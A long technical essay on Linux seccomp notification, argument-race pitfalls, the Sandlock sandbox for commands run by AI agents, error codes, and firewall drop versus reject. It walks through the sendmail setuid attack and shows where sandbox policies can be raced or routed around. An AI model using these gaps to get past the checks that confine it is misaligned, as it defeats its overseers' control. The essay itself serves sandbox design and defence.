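The Linux kernel documentation for version 5.0 advised supervisors to copy all arguments into their own memory before making any policy decision, which "allows for an atomic decision". This was sound advice when a supervisor could only refuse a call or carry it out itself. Version 5.5 added "continue", which lets the kernel run the original call. A supervisor could then follow the advice and the kernel could still use a different address from the one it had approved.

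Approvals outside the kernel have the same weakness. If a person approves a command that runs `upload.sh`, and another process edits the script before the command starts, the script that runs is not the one the person approved. To be safe, the system would have to run the version the person saw, or at least confirm that the script hadn't changed and prevent changes until it had loaded.

### Container managers and the case for "continue"

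"Continue" exists because notification began as a way to permit operations rather than forbid them. According to Brauner, the LXD team worked out the first concrete details in early 2017. LXD is a program that manages Linux containers, which are groups of processes isolated from the rest of the machine. The administrator account in an unprivileged container has full rights inside the container but not over the host, so the kernel refuses some of its harmless requests.

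One example is `mknod`, which creates device nodes, the special files through which programs reach hardware and kernel services. A container that could create any device node could make one for the kernel's memory and take over the host, so the kernel refuses them all, even `/dev/zero`, which only supplies zero bytes. With notification, LXD receives the container's `mknod` request, checks it against the administrator's policy, and creates the node itself if the policy permits it. An ordinary filter could make the call report success but could not create the node.

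`mount` was harder because the file system type is a string behind a pointer, so the filter couldn't select only the mounts that needed LXD's help. LXD also received requests that the kernel would have granted the container anyway. Brauner's *seccomp: continue syscall from notifier* (2019), the patch that added the new reply, calls the need to perform all of these on the container's behalf "a huge security liability". The supervisor has more rights than the container, so if it misses any restriction on the caller, it may do something for the container that the container isn't allowed to do.

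Acting on the target's behalf therefore avoids the race but risks using the wrong privileges, while "continue" avoids that risk but allows the race. In LXD's case the race is harmless. Suppose the container asks to mount a temporary file system, which it is allowed to do itself, and LXD replies "continue". If another thread has meanwhile changed the type to a disk file system, the kernel checks that mount against the container's own limited rights and refuses it. In the upload example the kernel would not catch such a change, because it has no other reason to refuse the file-sharing host.

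Brauner expected readers to think of writing a general security policy in a supervisor, and told them, "No, you can't!" The manual is equally firm that notification must not be used to implement security policy, and Kinvolk's *Bringing seccomp notify to runc and Kubernetes* (2022) repeats the warning for people who write supervisors for those systems. Their reason is the race over pointer arguments, which applies only when the supervisor replies "continue". A supervisor that refuses the call or performs it from its own copy isn't exposed to that race. Despite his "No", Brauner's wording in *Seccomp Notify* limits the ban to calls that read data through pointers.

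User notification can also let a program bypass a tracer when filters are stacked. The kernel ranks notify as stricter than trace, so if one filter returns notify and another returns trace, the kernel consults only the supervisor. If the supervisor replies "continue", the call runs without the tracer examining it. This is an exception to the rule that a new filter can only add restrictions, so a sandbox that relies on a tracer has to stop the program inside it from installing a filter that returns notify.

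Graber's *Safer containers through system call interception* describes how LXD's developers kept extending the list of calls they handle, including `sysinfo` (which reports memory and load) and calls that load small programs into the kernel. They wanted to eliminate the need for privileged containers, whose administrators have real power over the host.

### Sandlock: supervising code that an agent runs

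Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, use notification to restrict programs rather than to help them. Sandlock confines the commands, scripts and plugins that AI agents run on a developer's computer, and needs no administrator rights. It puts every rule it can into the kernel. Landlock, a Linux security module that lets ordinary programs restrict themselves, handles fixed rules about file paths and network ports, and an ordinary seccomp filter blocks some calls outright. The supervisor receives only calls whose answer depends on something known at the moment of the call:

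| Calls sent to the supervisor | What it does with them |
|---|---|
| `connect` and the calls that send data | Checks the destination, and redirects web requests to a local proxy if there are rules for them |
| `bind` | Claims a local network address on the program's behalf |
| Calls that start processes | Counts them against a limit |
| Calls that reserve memory | Adds up the total against a limit |
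| Calls that open, create, rename, delete or list files | Diverts changes into a separate copy |
| Calls that launch programs | Holds them while the agent software's own code inspects the arguments |

For the refused upload, Sandlock checks the destination, which a filter alone couldn't do. It looks up the storage server's address once, at the start, and keeps it for the whole run, because a hostname too can change between check and use if whoever controls it points it at a new machine. When the agent's command calls `connect`, the supervisor duplicates the socket, copies the destination, checks that the request is still live, and compares the copy with the list. It then either makes the connection using its own copy or returns an error. Calls that send data need the same handling because some can specify their own destination.

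Checking addresses is still coarse, because if the file-sharing host and a permitted service share an address, the list can't block one and allow the other. Sandlock's proxy can apply rules to the host name and path of a web request, but for encrypted traffic this works only if the confined program trusts a certificate that Sandlock supplies.

Launching a program is the one case where Sandlock can't act from its own copy of the arguments, because a process has to replace itself. The supervisor must reply "continue", and the kernel then reads the arguments again. So that nothing can change them in between, Sandlock uses Linux's debugging interface to freeze every other thread and process that shares the caller's memory before it reads them. If the machine's settings forbid this, Sandlock refuses the launch with EPERM. Wang and Zheng use the arguments as a signal, for example to cut off the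 network once a setup script ends and untrusted code begins. They don't rely on them for containment, because hostile code can rename `curl` or write its own version.

Sandlock also keeps the confined command waiting until its supervisor is attached, so no untrusted code runs before then. If it can't enforce a rule without a race condition, it refuses the operation.

Wang and Zheng measured Sandlock's overhead on a laptop-class processor with 8 GB of memory. Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command, and Docker, a standard container system, took roughly 44 times as long as Sandlock from start to finish. In a test that sent 256-byte messages back and forth between two sandboxed programs, asking the supervisor raised the median round trip from 20 to 55 microseconds. The slowest one per cent of round trips went from taking at least 33 microseconds to at least 114. These delays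 hardly matter to an agent whose calls to a language model take between a tenth of a second and ten seconds.

A benchmark of the Redis database found no measurable slowdown, but it ran under Sandlock's default static rules, so it provides little evidence about the supervisor's speed. Wang and Zheng didn't report how much sending file operations through the supervisor slows a program, which could matter more for a software build that opens thousands of files. Sandlock enforced the policy correctly in all ten of their security test cases, which included reading a file outside the permitted folders and contacting an unlisted host. None of the cases tested an attempt to win the race, so the argument that Sandlock resists it is based on the design.

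Sandlock can discard a command's changes to files after the command runs, but it can't take back anything the command has sent over the network. Wang and Zheng propose holding outgoing web requests in the proxy until the agent software accepts the command's work. Whether to allow the upload would then be a second kind of deferred decision, and the program would either wait for its reply or continue on the assumption that one will come.

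### Asking a person about files

Sandlock uses Landlock's fixed rules to decide which file paths a program may use, and never refers those decisions to a supervisor while the program runs. Tingmao Wang's *Landlock supervise* (2025) had explained why doing so through seccomp notification is difficult. Many different calls take file paths, and to avoid the race, a supervisor would have to carry out all of them itself. Wang expected this to be "extremely complex" and to slow everything down.

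His proposal adds the question to Landlock. Landlock checks an access after the kernel has copied the path and found the file, so a thread that rewrites the path can't change what the person is approving. In his demonstration, `ls /` pauses while the terminal shows the program and the directory it is trying to read, and offers "yes", "always" and "no". He answers yes, and the listing appears. When a later command tries to add a line to `/etc/profile`, he answers no, and the shell prints "Permission denied".

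The patches were a proof of concept, and a known fault caused a spurious request to create a file during the demonstration. Wang (2026) was still discussing the idea on the kernel's security mailing list in February 2026. By then he had learned that two other security modules, TOMOYO and Ubuntu's version of AppArmor, already had similar prompts.

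## How programs read a refusal: EPERM, EACCES and ENOSYS

Returning an error works only if the program handles it sensibly. Most programs check errno for the one or two values their developers expected and branch accordingly. A filter that returns the wrong value can therefore break a program that had a working fallback.

### What each code means

EPERM, "Operation not permitted", means that the operation requires a privilege or ownership the process lacks. An ordinary user gets it for trying to set the system clock or change the permissions on someone else's file. EACCES, "Permission denied", means that the permissions on a particular object, usually a file, rule out the kind of access the process requested. ENOSYS, "Function not implemented", means that the kernel has no such system call, typically because the program is newer than the kernel.

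After EPERM, a well-written program reports the refusal and leaves the operation alone. Repeating the call won't help, and achieving the same effect another way would go against someone's decision. After EACCES, the program reports which object it couldn't use, or tries another if that would do as well. For example, the library function `execvp` searches a list of directories for a program. If it gets EACCES for a matching file, it tries the next directory, and it returns EACCES only if it finds no other copy it can run. After ENOSYS, a program should fall back on an older call that does the same job.

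EPERM and EACCES overlap. A user who lacks the privilege to open a low-numbered network port gets EACCES instead of EPERM. When a local firewall rule blocks a connection, `connect` can return either. Programs mostly treat both as refusals, so the overlap does little harm. Confusing either with ENOSYS is worse, because a program that gets ENOSYS has no reason to think the operation was refused.

If the uploading program gets EPERM when it tries to open a connection, it can tell the user that the connection isn't allowed and leave the report on disk. If it gets ENOSYS, its author may have written it to try another way to connect.

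### Old profiles and new system calls

Container software normally comes with a default seccomp profile, a list of the system calls that programs in a container may make. The standard for such software comes from the Open Container Initiative (OCI), an industry body. Weimer (2020), in *Document OCI seccomp filter interactions & workaround*, notes that this standard required every unlisted call to fail with EPERM. A program therefore got the same error number whether a call was unlisted because the profile's author had judged it unsafe or because it didn't exist when the profile was written.

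This caused trouble for the GNU C library, glibc, through which most Linux programs make their system calls. Its developers want to use new calls where the kernel has them, but the library must also run on older kernels. So it tries the new call first. For `clone3`, a newer call for creating threads and processes, the logic was:

```
result = clone3(new-style arguments)
if it succeeded, or the error is not ENOSYS:
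    return result
otherwise:
    return clone(old-style arguments)
```

On an old kernel, `clone3` fails with ENOSYS and the library uses `clone` instead. On a new kernel, `clone3` works unless an old container profile blocks it with EPERM. In that case, the library passes the error to the program without trying `clone`, which the profile would have allowed.

The first urgent case was `faccessat2`, which checks whether a process may read, write or execute a file. It supports options that the older kernel call lacks, and without it glibc has to emulate them. Weimer, a glibc developer, objected to treating EPERM like ENOSYS and emulating in both cases, because the real call can also legitimately return EPERM. If the kernel had refused for a genuine reason, glibc would be replacing a security decision with an emulation that he describes as insecure.

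`clone3` affected many more programs, because nearly every large program creates threads. In *RFC: Disable clone3 for glibc 2.34*, posted in July 2021 shortly before that version's release, Weimer (2021) asked whether the library should stop using the call. According to reports, `clone3` always failed with EPERM in the Docker containers of GitHub Actions, a service that automatically builds and tests software. Weimer hesitated to disable it because a forthcoming hardware defence against hijacked programs might need it.

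The errors that users saw gave little hint of the cause. Levin (2021), in *clone3 and glibc 2.34 in container*, reported that `chronyd`, a program that keeps a machine's clock accurate, printed its version and then stopped with "Fatal error : pthread_create() failed". `pthread_create` is the library function that starts a thread. The message doesn't mention a permission, a filter or a system call. Levin found the failing call in the log of the host machine, outside the container, where it was identified only as number 435. The action code in those log entries is the one for seccomp's log action, which lets calls through, so the entries probably come from a run under a log-only filter.

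Valgrind, a tool for finding memory errors, had the same problem with `statx`, a newer call for reading a file's details. One of its developers complained of "really obscure errors that are really hard to diagnose". Programs built with musl, a smaller C library, also broke.

Many users got their software working again by removing the protection. Weimer repaired one failing GitHub job by adding the option `seccomp=unconfined`, which turns the filter off. That option wasn't available while building a container image. A later change links to the bug report *seccomp filter should return ENOSYS for unknown syscalls*. The change concerns a Fedora 37 build that failed because the filter returned the wrong error number for `close_range`, a harmless call that closes many files at once. The change's author got round the problem by running the container in privileged mode, which removed most of the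 container's isolation.

### Probing for the real reason

Weimer's message of November 2020 proposed a section for the kernel's own documentation. It advised developers of new system calls to make sure that each one had some harmless misuse that always produced an error other than EPERM. A program that got EPERM could then find out where it came from:

1. The program makes the new call and gets EPERM.
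2. It makes the call again with arguments that can't be valid, such as a null pointer or a file descriptor of −1.
3. If the error is now about the bad argument, the kernel has the call and examined the request. The first EPERM was a real refusal, and the program should report it.
4. If the error is still EPERM, a filter probably stopped both calls before the kernel looked at them. The program should treat this like ENOSYS and use its fallback.

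This works because a profile that doesn't list a call refuses it whatever the arguments are. Weimer admitted that the method was "somewhat hackish", but programs could use it without waiting for a kernel or container update. The conclusion in step 4 is only probable, because a filter that blocked the call on purpose would produce the same result as one whose author had never heard of the call. In that case the program would use its fallback even though the block was deliberate, although the filter would still check the older call.

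The proposal started an argument about who was at fault. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, thought EPERM was the right answer because seccomp was refusing permission, and ENOSYS would be wrong because the call existed. Christoph Hellwig, another kernel developer, suggested programs should detect such containers and refuse to run in them. Jann Horn suggested a milder remedy, having the kernel test each new filter with an unused call number and log a warning if the filter returned EPERM. Brauner (2020), replying on the kernel mailing list, wanted no change to the kernel. He called the OCI standard broken and said container developers had ignored the argument for ENOSYS "for _years_".

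Kroah-Hartman's reading fits a call that the profile's author rejected, but it fits poorly when the call appeared two years after the profile, because nobody had decided whether to allow it. Contributors to the bug report eventually said that container software was using the same code for calls that a profile deliberately excluded and calls that its author couldn't have known about.

### runc's rule and its side effect

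runc is the program that Docker and many other container tools use to start containers. Sarai (2021), in *seccomp: prepend -ENOSYS stub to all filters*, called the EPERM default "a fairly significant mistake" and added a rule to separate the two situations. Linux numbers its system calls roughly in the order in which developers add them, so a call with a higher number than anything in the profile is probably newer than the profile. runc now puts a short check in front of the filter. If the number is higher than the highest one the profile mentions, the call fails with ENOSYS. Otherwise the filter decides as before, and an unlisted call usually gets EPERM. In Sarai's tests the check added about 10 instructions to a filter of about 900. runc leaves it out if the profile allows or merely logs unlisted calls.

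Oddly, this rule makes the error a program gets for an unlisted system call depend on the highest-numbered call that the profile does list. The table shows the results for `clone3` (435) and `faccessat2` (439) when the profile lists neither.

| Highest call number in the profile | Reply to `clone3` (435) | Reply to `faccessat2` (439) |
|---|---|---|
| 434 | ENOSYS | ENOSYS |
| 436 (`close_range`) | EPERM | ENOSYS |
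| 440 (`process_madvise`) | EPERM | EPERM |

An administrator who permits `close_range` changes the reply to `clone3`, and every program that creates threads may stop working. Weimer suspected that this had happened on GitHub. Sarai had written a January 2021 update to Docker's profile that added several new calls, including `close_range` but not `clone3`. The highest number also depends on the installed libseccomp library. runc ignores any call whose name the library doesn't recognise, so the same profile can produce different errors on two machines.

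Sarai defended the principle that leaving a call off an allow-list should count as a decision to forbid it, if the call existed when the list was written. But he hadn't expected the rule to catch out Docker's own maintainers, and conceded to Weimer that it seemed "a bit too complicated". Szabolcs Nagy, another contributor to the glibc discussion, thought runc should return ENOSYS for everything unless a profile asked for a different error. Sarai replied that he would have done this if he were starting afresh, but existing profiles relied on EPERM for old calls such as `clone` and `unshare`, which container authors block on purpose. Nagy then suggested returning EPERM for call numbers below 403 and ENOSYS from there on. A fixed boundary would have been easier to understand, but Sarai had already spent a week or two trying and failing to make libseccomp generate such filters. In the longer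 term, he wanted each profile to specify the kernel version its author had in mind.

A separate change, *seccomp: allow to override default errno return code* (Scrivano, 2021), let profiles set the default error. Previously, the OCI standard allowed a profile to set an error for each call it listed, but fixed the error for all other calls at EPERM. The FreeIPA project, for which Levin had reported the `chronyd` failure, used the new field to switch its test containers to ENOSYS. Sarai pointed out that this couldn't solve the problem by itself. A single default, whatever its value, still covers both forbidden and unknown calls. It also applies when a profile permits a call only with certain arguments and the program uses others.

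The field also took a number rather than a name, and error numbers differ between processors. ENOSYS is 38 on most of them, 89 on MIPS and 90 on 64-bit SPARC, so a profile that specifies error 38 produces an unrelated error on a MIPS machine. Docker's developers discovered this when one of their tests failed on MIPS, and they wrote separate rules for the two cases.

### Answering ENOSYS on purpose

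For `clone3`, Docker's developers stopped relying on runc's rule and wrote ENOSYS into the profile. They did this to make glibc use `clone` instead, not to report whether the kernel supports `clone3`. They preferred `clone` because a filter can check what it does.

Both calls can create an ordinary thread, but with certain flags they also create new namespaces, the separate views of users, networks and files from which Linux builds containers. Docker wants to permit threads and refuse most programs the right to make namespaces. `clone` receives its flags as a plain number, which the filter can read. `clone3` receives a pointer to a structure that contains the flags, and the filter can't follow it. A filter therefore has to allow all uses of `clone3` or none. Gravi and Berrangé (2021), in *seccomp: add support for "clone3" syscall in default policy*, chose none, with ENOSYS as the error:

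1. A program in the container asks glibc for a new thread.
2. glibc calls `clone3`, and the filter returns ENOSYS.
3. glibc calls `clone` with the flags for an ordinary thread.
4. The filter reads the flags and allows the call.

If the program had asked for a new namespace, the filter would have refused the request at the last step. The rule doesn't apply to containers that hold CAP_SYS_ADMIN, a broad administrative right, because Docker lets them create namespaces anyway. Berrangé used the same method for QEMU to tell new threads from new processes. He noted that the method would need to be reconsidered if Linux ever supported a processor that had only `clone3`.

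Whether a false ENOSYS is acceptable depends on what the program does with it. A contributor to the runc bug report defended it, arguing that a filter that returns ENOSYS imitates an older kernel. Portable programs have to handle older kernels anyway, so their developers have already written and tested the code that will run. The program also gets the most important fact right, that the call didn't take place, even though the reason it receives is false.

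Returning ENOSYS for a blocked call can make the failure harder to diagnose. As with a crashed supervisor, the error points to an old kernel, not to the container's profile. If the fallback works, no one investigates, and the program may lack a feature or a protection that only the newer call provides. With `faccessat2`, for example, a filter that returned ENOSYS indefinitely would keep glibc on the insecure emulation, so allowing the new call is better there. EPERM can be hard to diagnose too. In the same bug report, a user found 32-bit programs failing with EPERM on `statx`, which the profile allowed, and runc's maintainers couldn't immediately say why.

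ENOSYS suits `clone3` because the profile's author wants programs to fall back to `clone`. The upload policy is meant to stop programs from finding another way, so EPERM, which is also true, is more useful there. If the filter returned ENOSYS when a program tried to open a connection, it would encourage the program to try another method, and any method the filter didn't cover would defeat the policy.

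### A privilege drop that did not happen

A program can detect that its call failed even when the error number gives the wrong reason. But in 2000, because of a flaw in Linux, a program's attempt to give up administrator rights could fail without returning an error.

The mail program sendmail was installed to run with the rights of root, the administrator account, no matter who started it. It needed those rights for some of its work and then gave them up with `setuid`. A process has a real user ID, which identifies the user who started it, an effective ID, which determines its current rights, and a saved ID, to which it can return. If the process is privileged, `setuid` changes all three and the process can't go back; otherwise, it changes only the effective ID.

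Linux had begun to divide root's powers into separate capabilities, and the one called CAP_SETUID determined which of these behaviours a process got. As Sendmail (2000) explained in a security advisory, kernels up to version 2.2.15 let an ordinary user take this capability away from a program that was about to run as root. An attack could go like this:

1. The attacker removes CAP_SETUID from the capabilities that new programs can receive, and starts sendmail.
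2. sendmail runs as root, but without that capability.
3. It calls `setuid` with the attacker's own user ID in order to give up root permanently.
4. The kernel treats it as an unprivileged process, changes the effective ID and leaves the saved ID as root. The call returns 0, for success.
5. sendmail carries on as if it had lost its rights, although any code running inside it can get them back with `setuid(0)`.

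Checking the return value of setuid didn't help, because the call had succeeded under the rule for unprivileged processes. Linux Today's *sendmail.net* (2000) quotes Alan Cox, who fixed the kernel, warning that the flaw affected "even those that check that the setuid call succeeded".

Without the capability, the kernel could also return an ordinary error, which happened when a program running as root tried to switch to a user ID that was neither its real nor its saved ID. A program that didn't check the result would continue with full rights. Accounts differ on whether the false success or the ignored error made sendmail vulnerable, but in both cases an unprivileged user caused a security precaution to fail inside a privileged program.

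Sendmail's developers responded by testing the effect of the call instead of its return value. After giving up root, version 8.10.2 tries to become root again with `setuid(0)`. This should fail, and if it succeeds, sendmail refuses to continue. The advisory still urged users to install kernel 2.2.16, because any other program that started as root and later gave it up could have the same problem.

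### Why unprivileged filters require no_new_privs

A seccomp filter that fakes the success of `setuid` could have brought this attack back, because a filter stays in place when a process launches another program. Sendmail's extra test would not stop it, because the user ID is a plain number that a filter can read. A malicious filter could report success for the attacker's ID and return EPERM for `setuid(0)`, which is the result the test checks for.

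The kernel therefore has to provide the defence, and it does so by requiring unprivileged processes to set the `no_new_privs` option before they install a filter. If a process with this option starts sendmail, sendmail runs with the user's own rights and has no root privileges for an attacker to exploit. Child processes inherit the option, and nothing can switch it off. According to the Linux man-pages, if a process has neither the option nor CAP_SYS_ADMIN, installing a filter fails with EACCES.

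Lutomirski (2012) made the connection to sendmail during the design of seccomp filters. He wrote that anything that changes how system calls behave can make existing programs malfunction, and that this is dangerous when the change carries over into a program with more rights than the user who made the change. Requiring `no_new_privs` rules out that group of attacks. He added that the option is not a sandbox and on its own does little to limit a hostile program. Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag* also notes that a process that already has the necessary rights can still call `setuid`.

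A drawback of the rule is that commands such as `sudo`, which give a user more rights, don't work in a process with the option set. The rule also doesn't protect against an administrator's mistakes. The kernel lets a container manager running as root install a filter that returns a false success for `setuid`.

### Forbidden, unavailable or temporarily failed

The dispute over containers was about telling a forbidden call from an unavailable one, but a call can also fail for a reason that will pass. If a user already has as many processes as the system allows, the kernel refuses to create another thread and returns EAGAIN, "Resource temporarily unavailable". The same request may succeed as soon as another process ends. A program that wants a thread should therefore react differently to each of the three situations, and so should the program that wants to upload the report:

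| Situation | Typical code | What to do about the thread | What to do about the upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | EPERM or EACCES | Do without it and report the refusal | Tell the user, or use the company's storage server |
| Unavailable | ENOSYS | Use the older `clone` | Use an older way of making the connection |
| Temporarily failed | EAGAIN | Wait and try again | Wait and try again |

A program that treats a temporary failure as a prohibition gives up on an upload that would have worked a minute later. If it treats a prohibition as a temporary failure, it keeps repeating a request that will never succeed. If it treats a prohibition as a missing feature, it tries other ways to reach the file-sharing host and may find one that works.

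## Firewalls: silent drop or explicit reject

When a firewall silently drops the upload, the program gets ETIMEDOUT. That error could also mean that the file-sharing host was down or that someone had unplugged a cable, so a well-written program waits and tries again, as it would after any temporary failure. If the firewall explicitly rejects the upload, the program gets a notice without the wait, but anyone probing the network for a way in gets the same notice. Network administrators have disagreed for decades about whether that matters.

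### What happens to the first packet

The program uploads over TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic and file transfers. A TCP connection starts with three packets: the client sends a SYN, the server answers with a SYN-ACK, and the client confirms with an ACK. In the example, the company's firewall sits between the program's machine and the internet and stops the exchange at the first packet. With a reject rule, this happens:

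1. The program calls `connect`, and its kernel sends a SYN to the file-sharing host.
2. The firewall finds that the destination isn't on the allow-list and discards the packet.
3. The firewall sends back a TCP reset or an ICMP error message.
4. The kernel matches the reply to the waiting connection, and `connect` fails.

A port is a number that identifies a service on a machine, such as 443 for encrypted web traffic. If no program is listening on a port, the machine normally refuses connections to it by sending a reset. The firewall forges a reset that appears to come from the file-sharing host, and the program gets ECONNREFUSED, "Connection refused". Whoever reads that error will probably assume the request reached the host.

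ICMP is the protocol that internet devices use to report delivery problems. Its "destination unreachable" message includes a code for the cause, and a firewall that rejects a connection can use the code for "administratively prohibited". The Linux kernel receives this code but translates it into the general error EHOSTUNREACH, so the program prints "No route to host" instead of the real reason.

When a firewall explicitly rejects a connection, the program fails after one round trip to the firewall, usually a few milliseconds on an office network. With a drop rule, the firewall discards the client's SYN without replying. TCP resends unacknowledged packets because networks often lose them, so the client's kernel resends the SYN and keeps waiting.

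### How long the client waits

Linux used to wait 1 second after the first SYN and double the wait after each resend. By default it resent the packet six times, then waited once more before giving up. Since version 6.5 it has started with several equal waits:

```
Before Linux 6.5:  1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64                  = 127 seconds
Since Linux 6.5:   1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64  = 131 seconds
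```

Under the older schedule, a first wait of *w* seconds and *n* resends give a total wait of *w* × (2^(*n*+1) − 1) seconds. *TCP Connect Timeout (Client Side)*, a page of programming notes, gives a total of about 180 seconds for kernels before 3.7, which resent the packet five times. With a first wait of 3 seconds, the usual value then, the formula gives 189 seconds.

*Number of retries*, another set of notes on Linux's TCP settings, dates the newer schedule to version 6.5. Morley (2023) explains in *tcp*, the patch that introduced the schedule, that doubling the wait from the start was too cautious when a network link had failed. Resending quickly helps routers find a working path sooner, and Apple's operating systems had done it for over a decade. The default number of retries is still six, but the kernel now adds four more at the start, so the client sends 11 SYNs instead of 7.

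None of this helps when a firewall drops every copy. The client now sends seven packets in the first ten seconds instead of four, but it still takes more than two minutes to time out. If the file-sharing host has two addresses and the program tries them in turn, the wait is 262 seconds. Many programs set a shorter limit, which saves time, but the user still gets the same uninformative error.

### Clients that did not understand the refusal

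An explicit reject makes a connection attempt fail quickly only if the client acts on it. In April 1996, a Linux user reported on the kernel mailing list that Windows NT and Windows 95 didn't handle the firewall's ICMP messages correctly and kept trying to connect until they timed out. Cox (1996), in *firewall, reject*, suggested taking the problem to Microsoft and said rejects also caused problems for older machines running HP-UX, Hewlett-Packard's Unix.

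At the time, Linux's firewall sent a message like "port unreachable". Another correspondent asked whether it should instead send one of the "administratively prohibited" codes. Cox was willing to make the change if somebody tested it, but warned that these codes produced "bizarre error messages" on some older hosts.

With clients like these, a reject took as long as a drop and used an extra packet. A TCP reset is more dependable because every TCP implementation has to handle resets. An administrator is therefore in much the same position as Docker's developers were with `clone3`. Clients are more likely to mishandle the accurate reply than the forged reset, which gets them to stop.

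### Forged senders, floods and lost replies

Volunteer analysts at the SANS Internet Storm Center watch for attacks on the internet. The center's article *Silent Drop vs Reject Firewall rules* recommends silent drop while conceding that it violates some internet standards. Its main author asks, "Why tell the bad guy what you're blocking?" and says he wouldn't buy a firewall that lacked the option.

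One of his reasons for dropping packets silently is that attackers forge sender addresses. If an attacker writes a victim's address into a packet, a firewall that rejects the packet sends its reply to the victim. By sending such packets to thousands of firewalls, the attacker can flood the victim with replies. A firewall that drops the packets sends no reply, so it can't add to the flood.

The benefit is modest. A reset or a short ICMP error is roughly as large as the SYN that prompted it, so the attacker hides the source of the traffic but gains little extra volume. A site with a public web server also has at least one port that answers forged SYNs anyway. The server may answer each one several times, since it resends its SYN-ACK when no confirmation arrives.

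Replies also use the firewall owner's bandwidth. Suehring and Ziegler (2005), in *Linux Firewalls, Third Edition*, consider silent drop "almost always the better choice", and their first reason is that error replies double the traffic. That is about right for packets as small as a SYN. The extra traffic matters most on lines that receive much faster than they send, such as many home connections. Suppose a line can receive 20 megabits per second and send 1. An attack at 2 megabits per second uses a tenth of the incoming capacity, but answering every packet would take twice the outgoing capacity. The owner might then be unable to log in from elsewhere to deal with the attack.

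Limiting how fast replies are sent prevents most of this. *Obscure settings*, part of a guide to Linux networking, describes how older kernels could limit the rate of ICMP "unreachable" notices. On typical hardware, a setting of 50 allowed two per second after an initial burst of up to six. Firewall rules can impose a similar limit on resets. An honest user who makes an occasional mistake then still gets a fast answer, while a flood gets almost none. However, honest users may also get no answer while the flood lasts.

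SANS also argues that a rejection may never reach its target. A researcher named Gont had found that an attacker could break other people's TCP connections with forged ICMP errors, so many networks blocked some incoming ICMP errors. Another defence was to ignore the first few. This makes ICMP refusals unreliable, but it is a poor reason to withhold them, because a client that never receives the refusal waits exactly as long as it would have after a drop. Within a company's own network, the administrator can also make sure that the messages get through.

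### What a port scanner learns

Attackers find services to attack by using a port scanner, a program that sends a packet to many ports and classifies each port by the reply. The most important difference is between TCP and UDP, a simpler protocol that has no opening exchange and carries traffic such as most domain name lookups.

| Reply to the scanner's packet | What it suggests about a TCP port | What it suggests about a UDP port |
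|---|---|---|
| SYN-ACK, or data from a service | Open | Open |
| TCP reset | Closed, or a firewall imitating a closed port | (UDP has no resets) |
| ICMP "port unreachable" | A firewall with a reject rule | Closed, or a firewall with a reject rule |
| ICMP "administratively prohibited" | A firewall with a reject rule | A firewall with a reject rule |
| Silence | A firewall with a drop rule, or no working machine | A service that ignored the packet, or a firewall with a drop rule |

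For TCP, dropping packets hides very little. An open port has to answer to be usable, so a scanner finds the same open ports whether the firewall rejects or drops packets to the others. Dropping packets also reveals the firewall, because an unprotected machine would send a reset from each closed port. If the firewall sends a forged reset instead, the blocked port resembles an ordinary closed port to the scanner.

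The resemblance isn't perfect. Arkin (2001), in *DENY x REJECT*, a message to a mailing list for security testers, points out that the details of a reset can identify the firewall's operating system. A tester who compares packets may also notice that two machines are answering for one address.

Dropping packets does hide something from UDP scans. According to SANS, the widely used scanner Nmap treats a UDP port as open unless it receives a message that the port is closed. Suppose a firewall rejects everything except ports 53 and 123, and the services on those two ports ignore the scanner's meaningless packet. Every other port returns a refusal, so the attacker knows to investigate those two even though neither replied. SANS calls this reverse mapping. If the firewall drops the packets instead, all the ports look the same. The attacker can still send a proper name lookup to port 53 and see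 whether it answers, so dropping best protects services that the attacker doesn't know how to address.

Even then, silence reveals that there is a firewall. Arkin describes a test that sends a packet to each of a few UDP ports that are almost certainly closed. An unprotected machine would return "port unreachable", so if nothing comes back, Arkin considers it 99.9 per cent certain that a firewall is in the way. In the same message he calls it a mistake to configure a firewall to reject packets, because a firewall should be as transparent as possible, but by his own test a firewall that drops them isn't transparent either.

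The other argument for dropping packets is that it slows scanners down, which is true of the crudest ones. A scanner that calls `connect` on ports 1 to 1023 in turn, and waits for Linux to time out each attempt, takes about 37 hours to get through a silent firewall. With a 5-second timeout per port it takes 85 minutes, and if it also tries 100 ports at once, it takes under a minute. Better scanners build their own packets and don't use the kernel's timers.

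Limiting the rate of rejects can also slow a scan. At two ICMP answers per second, a scanner needs more than eight minutes to get an answer from each of those 1,023 ports.

A silent drop inconveniences legitimate users more than attackers. An attacker can usually leave a scan running and come back later, but an employee whose program hangs for two minutes can't avoid the delay so easily, and may not know that the request broke a rule. The services that a silent drop hides are mainly UDP ones.

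### Reject for insiders, drop for outsiders

SANS's own handlers don't all drop everything. Swa Frantzen tries to drop packets from the "bad" side and reject those from the "good" side, adding that these needn't correspond to outside and inside. A colleague recommends rejects for rules that stop internal machines from "calling out", because the cause is more often a mistake than malice and the error makes it easier to find. For the company in the example, the rules might be:

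```
from inside,  to a host on the allow-list:    accept
from inside,  to any other host:              reject
from outside, to a public service:            accept
from outside, to anything else:               drop
```

A firewall has less reason to drop packets silently when they come from inside the network. There is usually bandwidth to spare, and the administrator can find a machine that forges its address. The company may also want its employees to know the policy. The firewall therefore sends the uploading program an immediate refusal. Malicious software on an office machine gets the same refusal, but this reveals only that it can't reach this particular host, and a five-second timeout would have revealed nearly as much.

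Even an immediate refusal doesn't always convince people that the firewall is working. Frantzen lets administrators' machines send the usual network test packets through it, so that administrators can check it before blaming it.

Sometimes it makes sense to reject packets from outside too. The message Arkin was answering mentions ident, an old service on port 113. When a mail server received a connection, it would often connect back to that port on the sender's machine to look up which user was responsible. If the sender's firewall dropped this connection attempt, the sender's own mail might be delayed until the server's request timed out. If the firewall sent a reset instead, the server could carry on immediately.

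### 403 Forbidden or 404 Not Found

If the upload gets past the firewall, the web server may still refuse it. Every response in HTTP, the protocol of the web, has a three-digit status code, and the three situations that errno distinguishes have separate codes: 403 for a forbidden request, 501 for a method the server doesn't support, and 503 for a temporary failure, optionally with the number of seconds to wait.

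The HTTP standard defines status code 403 to mean that the server "understood the request but refuses to fulfill it". The server can explain why, but it doesn't have to. The client should not automatically repeat the request with the same credentials. It may try again with different ones, but the refusal might have nothing to do with credentials.

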